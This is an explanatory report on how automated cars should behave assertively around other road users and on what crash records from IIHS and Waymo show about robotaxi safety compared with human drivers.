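An "assertive" car might signal early what it is about to do, take its turn when it has the right of way, or threaten to cause a collision unless somebody yields. Designers should distinguish between these behaviors, and a good way to do so is to ask what happens if the other person doesn't react.

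Early signals are the easiest to justify. The car can indicate well before a lane change, move towards the side of its lane, or slow down gently from a distance so that a pedestrian can see it is stopping. If nobody notices, the car waits. Fox and colleagues' unpleasant result holds only when position is the sole signal, and they proposed other kinds of signalling to make collisions less likely.

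Taking the right of way is often safer than giving it up. If a car reaches a four-way stop first and then waits for everybody else, the other drivers can't tell who should go next, and two of them may set off together. The car should go when its turn comes and still brake if somebody else goes too. RSS permits similarly assertive moves, such as merging whenever the gap meets its minimum distances.

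The merge in the earlier example becomes acceptable if the automated car first speeds up to 15 metres per second. The gap then no longer shrinks after it pulls in, so it doesn't matter much whether the driver behind takes one second or three to notice. If it can't match speeds, it needs a gap of at least 10.5 metres to allow for the three-second reaction. A planner that builds a tree of possible futures can enforce this by keeping a branch in which the other driver never responds, and rejecting any merge that ends in a collision on that branch.

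Threatening to push forward fails the test of reducing risk, because the threat works only if the other person believes that not yielding could lead to a crash. If the car really would hit them, the policy adds risk to save time. If it wouldn't, pedestrians who meet these cars regularly will learn that the threat is a bluff and stop yielding.

Creeping towards people in a crosswalk is harder to classify. At 3 mph the car needs only about 0.8 metres to stop, so it can get quite close without much chance of hitting anyone. But the pedestrians can't know that it will stop, and somebody who is frail or startled may fall or step back into a cycle lane. Soni and Fox's "personal space" penalty depends on the discomfort this causes. A risk-reducing car could reasonably edge forward when it has a green light and people are still crossing against their signal, provided it stays farther from them than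 its stopping distance. It shouldn't do this when the pedestrians have the right of way.

A harmless car will still lose a lot of time in some places. Changing Lanes considers accepting the delay, fining people with evidence from the cars' cameras, and giving robotaxis separate lanes. It prefers social disapproval, perhaps helped by a loud alarm or a remote employee speaking through the car. Fines and alarms at least deter people without the car driving at them. Outside the stadium, the car can also take another street or let its passenger out a block early.

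## What the crash records show

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to work out how often its driverless cars crash. In July 2026 the insurers' research group IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance and show larger reductions in injuries. Neither set of figures can yet show whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths.

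### Counting crashes in the same way

Robotaxi companies report much smaller incidents than people do. Federal rules at first made companies report any physical contact, according to the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People usually have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't even then. In 2019, over half of American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police.

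This difference is large enough to reverse the result. In the IIHS data, driverless Waymos had 372 crashes of any severity on public roads over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in police records is 4.06 per million miles, so comparing the two directly would make Waymo's crash rate look 83% higher.

Researchers can correct for this by adjusting either the robotaxi count or the human one. IIHS removed the minor robotaxi crashes, while Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes. If 32% of those crashes go unreported, police records contain 68% of them, and the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded number.

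Researchers also have to use the same unit for robotaxi and human crash rates. In an example from Waymo, two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which counts as one crash in 200 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and hits a human-driven car, that counts as one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, although every car in the example had one crash per 100 miles. Researchers avoid this by counting vehicles in crashes rather than crashes.

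Finally, the self-driving cars and the human drivers have to be compared on similar roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). IIHS and Waymo therefore leave out freeways and compare the cars with people driving in the same urban areas.

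### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They dropped those that happened on private property, weren't crashes or involved a person driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Of these, 89 involved Waymos, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

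Those 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 901,500 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's much smaller number of crashes. If r is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate and n is the number of Waymo crashes, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

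r × e^(±1.96/√n)

When r is 0.32 and n is 64, the interval is 0.25 to 0.40, which means 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The table uses the same formula for each city.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −83% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −56% to −4% |
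| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −87% to −36% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −74% to +314% |

In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. That is a 4% increase, but one fewer crash would have made it a 48% reduction, so the Austin result provides almost no evidence about safety there.

San Francisco's sample is reasonably large, but the improvement there is much smaller than in Phoenix. The figure for human drivers covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco. Dense city streets usually have more crashes per mile, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage.

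Waymo also did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers in the sample did. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the expected number of crashes from 203 to 192 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

Waymos were in 14 crashes known to have injured someone, a rate of 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers. That is 81% lower, with an uncertainty interval from 68% to 89%. The severity of another seven crashes was unknown. Even if all seven caused injuries, the rate would still be 72% lower.

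Results for particular types of crash are less certain. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often, but the interval for that figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The sample included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymos were better or worse than people at avoiding these crashes.

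The study's main weakness is that it depends on judgement. The researchers were unsure about 39 of the 64 crashes but counted them anyway. Without those, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human one. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports from all companies. They found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the "no" ones. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But there were so many "no" crashes that 16% of them is a substantial number. If the same shares apply to driverless Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 crashes rather than 64, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human one.

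### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety page gives the following comparison. Some of the counts were calculated for this report from the page's published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
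|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the human benchmark is so much higher that the difference is statistically clear. The 95% interval is 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

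Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is sensible in principle, but it makes a big difference. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27 for the wider area. The correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is presumably due to the busier streets where Waymo operates, though the two methods differ in other ways.

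Combining the least favourable parts of each method means comparing Waymo's fuller count of its own injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) with IIHS's lower human rate (1.49). Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The exact size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline, but it is large even in this comparison.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers is largest in crashes where its car's own decisions matter and smallest where the driver behind decides the outcome. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88.

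Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an opened airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might plausibly have been to blame, a collision with a child in Santa Monica. However, Waymo wrote the reports and may have described its cars' behaviour favourably.

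Waymo's crash record did not get worse as its fleet grew. Its figures to December 2025 imply 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles. The next 100 million miles or so added about 61, slightly fewer per mile, although the later total also includes Atlanta. The number of crashes with a serious injury or death stayed at three, though the benchmark would have predicted about 20 more. This is an excellent result if the count is complete, but it may not be, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

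These figures do not include a recent crash in Phoenix. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 police were investigating a collision involving two Waymos that left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others with less serious injuries.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are rare, even among bad drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes over its 50 million miles, and it had none. But a car as deadly as the average human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

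*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes the first, in San Francisco in January 2025. A human driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light. The crash killed someone in another car, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. Understanding AI describes the second crash, in September 2025. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo pulled into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car. The rider died in hospital.

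Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that these figures give Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver. Two deaths in 127 million miles is one every 64 million, against one about every 80 million nationally. But the two rates count deaths differently. The national rate counts a death in a crash between two human drivers once against the combined mileage of both cars, while Waymo's rate counts a death in a crash with another car against Waymo's mileage alone. On city streets, one human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles driven, which is a higher rate than Waymo's. Two crashes are too few for either comparison to prove much.

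Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate figure for deaths. Its count of three crashes with a serious injury or death includes them, so it had presumably been in two or three fatal crashes by June 2026. At the IIHS rate for human drivers, six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. If Waymo were as deadly as human drivers, it would still have a 15% chance of three or fewer. It would need to have had no more than one to show a clear difference over that distance.

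How far Waymo must drive to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers depends on how safe its cars are. If their rate is a fifth of the human rate, Waymo needs about 330 million miles for an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. If it is half the human rate, Waymo needs about 1.1 billion. Zipper reports Koopman's estimate of about 2 billion. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that the company hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

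A small number of crashes can also make self-driving cars look more dangerous than they are. In July 2026, Hunter College and Open Plans claimed in a report that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller points out that one of the three crashes behind this figure was the January 2025 crash, in which the Waymo was waiting at a red light. With only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.3 to 4.4, and that doesn't account for the differences between New York and Waymo's cities.

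Waymo's very low rate of serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Koopman and Widen are more cautious, because one defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes. The confidence intervals above assume that crashes are independent, which would not be true if thousands of cars shared a fault.

### Doubts about the baseline

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he didn't have enough information to say whether Waymos were safer than human drivers. He said that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and that Waymo controls what data it shares.

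Leaving out freeways only partly addresses the first objection. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore do more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes are usually less severe. The human mileage data aren't detailed enough to correct for this. They also don't separate day from night, which may bias the comparison against Waymo, since 41% of its crashes were in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

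Waymo's critics have a weaker case on access to data, because anyone can download its mileage, its list of crashes and the human benchmarks. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told The Argument, for its article *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, that he could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash statistics. He would still like outsiders to do more of the analysis, such as classifying human crashes for the comparison. The IIHS study shows that outsiders can do much of this work, although it too relies on Waymo for the mileage.

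Empty trips complicate comparisons of injuries in robotaxis and human-driven taxis. Koopman estimates that a robotaxi is empty for half its miles and carries one person for the rest, an average of 0.5 people. A taxi with a human driver carries only the driver for half its miles and one passenger as well for the rest, an average of 1.5. Even if both crashed equally often, he would expect the robotaxi to cause a third as much harm to the people inside.

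Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. If their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, and every crash of unknown severity were counted as an injury crash, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes, still 61% fewer per mile than human drivers. Airbags also open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle.

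Critics also worry that robotaxis will increase traffic and therefore total crashes. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its safety benefit, but its own figures imply a much larger rise. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for each mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. Nobody can do the same calculation for deaths yet.

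Liu and Koopman object to combining years of results from different versions of the software, and Koopman suggests that companies reset the count after a major update. Resetting it would make every new version look unproven for months. A broad decline in safety should show up sooner. At about 15 million miles a month, Waymo would normally have about ten injury crashes, so a doubling would be noticeable within about a month. A fault that appears only in one rare situation could go unnoticed for much longer.

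### Risk moved to other people

Total deaths can fall while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, quote another researcher's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The car would save 900 lives overall, but the public might not accept it. Koopman and Widen argue that companies should avoid shifting risk to any identifiable group, particularly a vulnerable one such as children or road workers.

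Waymo's record so far doesn't show risk shifting towards pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The confidence interval for cyclists, for example, runs from 74% to 94% fewer injury crashes. But Waymo's published comparison doesn't separate children from adults, or people getting off a bus from other pedestrians, so a large overall improvement could hide an increase in risk for a small group.

Koopman and Widen also object that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide." In one of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. They want companies to show that their cars are in fewer crashes overall and at fault in fewer crashes.

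The two requirements are separate, and a company can often meet both by repairing the fault. The choice is harder if regulators want to stop the service until the repair is ready. By Waymo's figures, if people drove the 15 million miles its cars cover each month, they would have about 47 more injury crashes a month than the cars do. Regulators would have to weigh those extra crashes against the danger from the fault.

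### Failures that leave no crash

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and in December 2025 the company issued a recall to fix the problem. Cummings suggested that a flawed software update might have caused it. Waymo did not respond to that directly, but said it tests every major update rigorously.

An illegal pass adds to the crash rate only if the car hits somebody. If a fleet illegally passes 100 school buses a year and one pass in 10,000 hits a child, the fault would cause an average of one collision in a century. Nobody could detect the fault from the crash rate, but any parent watching would notice it, and a careful driver would not make even one such pass. Writing about the school buses, Koopman predicted that society would insist on judging robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the overall statistics show.

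Recalls in November 2026 addressed failures in handling closed freeway lanes and police officers' hand signals, two more problems that a crash rate can easily miss. Zipper mentions other mistakes that people would rarely make, such as driving into flood water or through a scene where police had drawn their guns.

Some failures lead to crashes that are left out of a robotaxi's crash rate. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, the company's comparison with human drivers leaves the crash out. Police records don't count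 such vehicles either, so the comparison is consistent, but the published rate misses some of the danger from stopping in a bad place.

The rate also may not reflect how badly a car behaves after a crash. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Staying still kept his foot trapped, although it would have protected the woman under the Cruise car in 2023.

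### Tesla, Zoox and the others

Outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for the other American companies. The IIHS sample includes 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without the companies' mileage, nobody can tell how common those crashes are.

Researchers judged that the self-driving car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 16% of Waymo's. A company could have a low percentage because its cars drive well or because other vehicles hit them unusually often.

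From August 2025 to mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and May Mobility two, according to Understanding AI. Some of these cars had a safety driver. One of May Mobility's crashes happened because the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering. Tesla reported no injury crashes in that period, after two in July 2025, but it redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't judge how the cars drove.

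A company with safe cars wouldn't need a huge fleet to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. If the cars had no injury crashes, about 2 million miles would be enough. At the IIHS rate for human drivers, people would average three injury crashes over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. The company would have to publish how many of its miles were driverless and where it drove them. A federal rule could require this, and Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly figures for each location.

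The Chinese companies are even harder to assess. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data. In early April its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes. This is the kind of shared failure that Koopman and Widen warned about, and without public data outsiders can't tell how it affected Apollo Go's overall record.

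### Separating the planner from the rest of the car

Crash rates measure the whole service, including the sensors, the software, the car's brakes and the remote staff, so they don't show how much of Waymo's improvement comes from designing the car to reduce risk rather than to copy human drivers.

Some of Waymo's safety advantage surely comes from avoiding human failings. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymos don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. A car trained to imitate sober, attentive people who keep to the limit would have the same advantages. Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, not the attentive reference driver used in simulated tests.

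Newer cars also have better safety equipment. Koopman and Widen describe how automatic emergency braking could make an automated car look safer than the average vehicle even if its driving software made it less safe. Better equipment seems to explain little of Waymo's safety record. Waymo's safety page describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

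The 68% reduction IIHS found is about twice what it predicted in 2020 for cars that perceive better than people but make the same decisions. The predictions covered a different group of crashes, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the large improvement at intersections, and it would be surprising if better sensors alone had produced that improvement.

A direct test would put two driving policies in otherwise identical cars, assign them at random to the same streets and compare the results. If one policy had Waymo's current injury crash rate and the other a rate 20% higher, each would need about 650 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace Waymo's cars drove in the first half of 2026, that would take more than six years. Near misses and hard braking are much more common than injuries, so a company could compare those within months, provided it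 first checked that they predict crashes.
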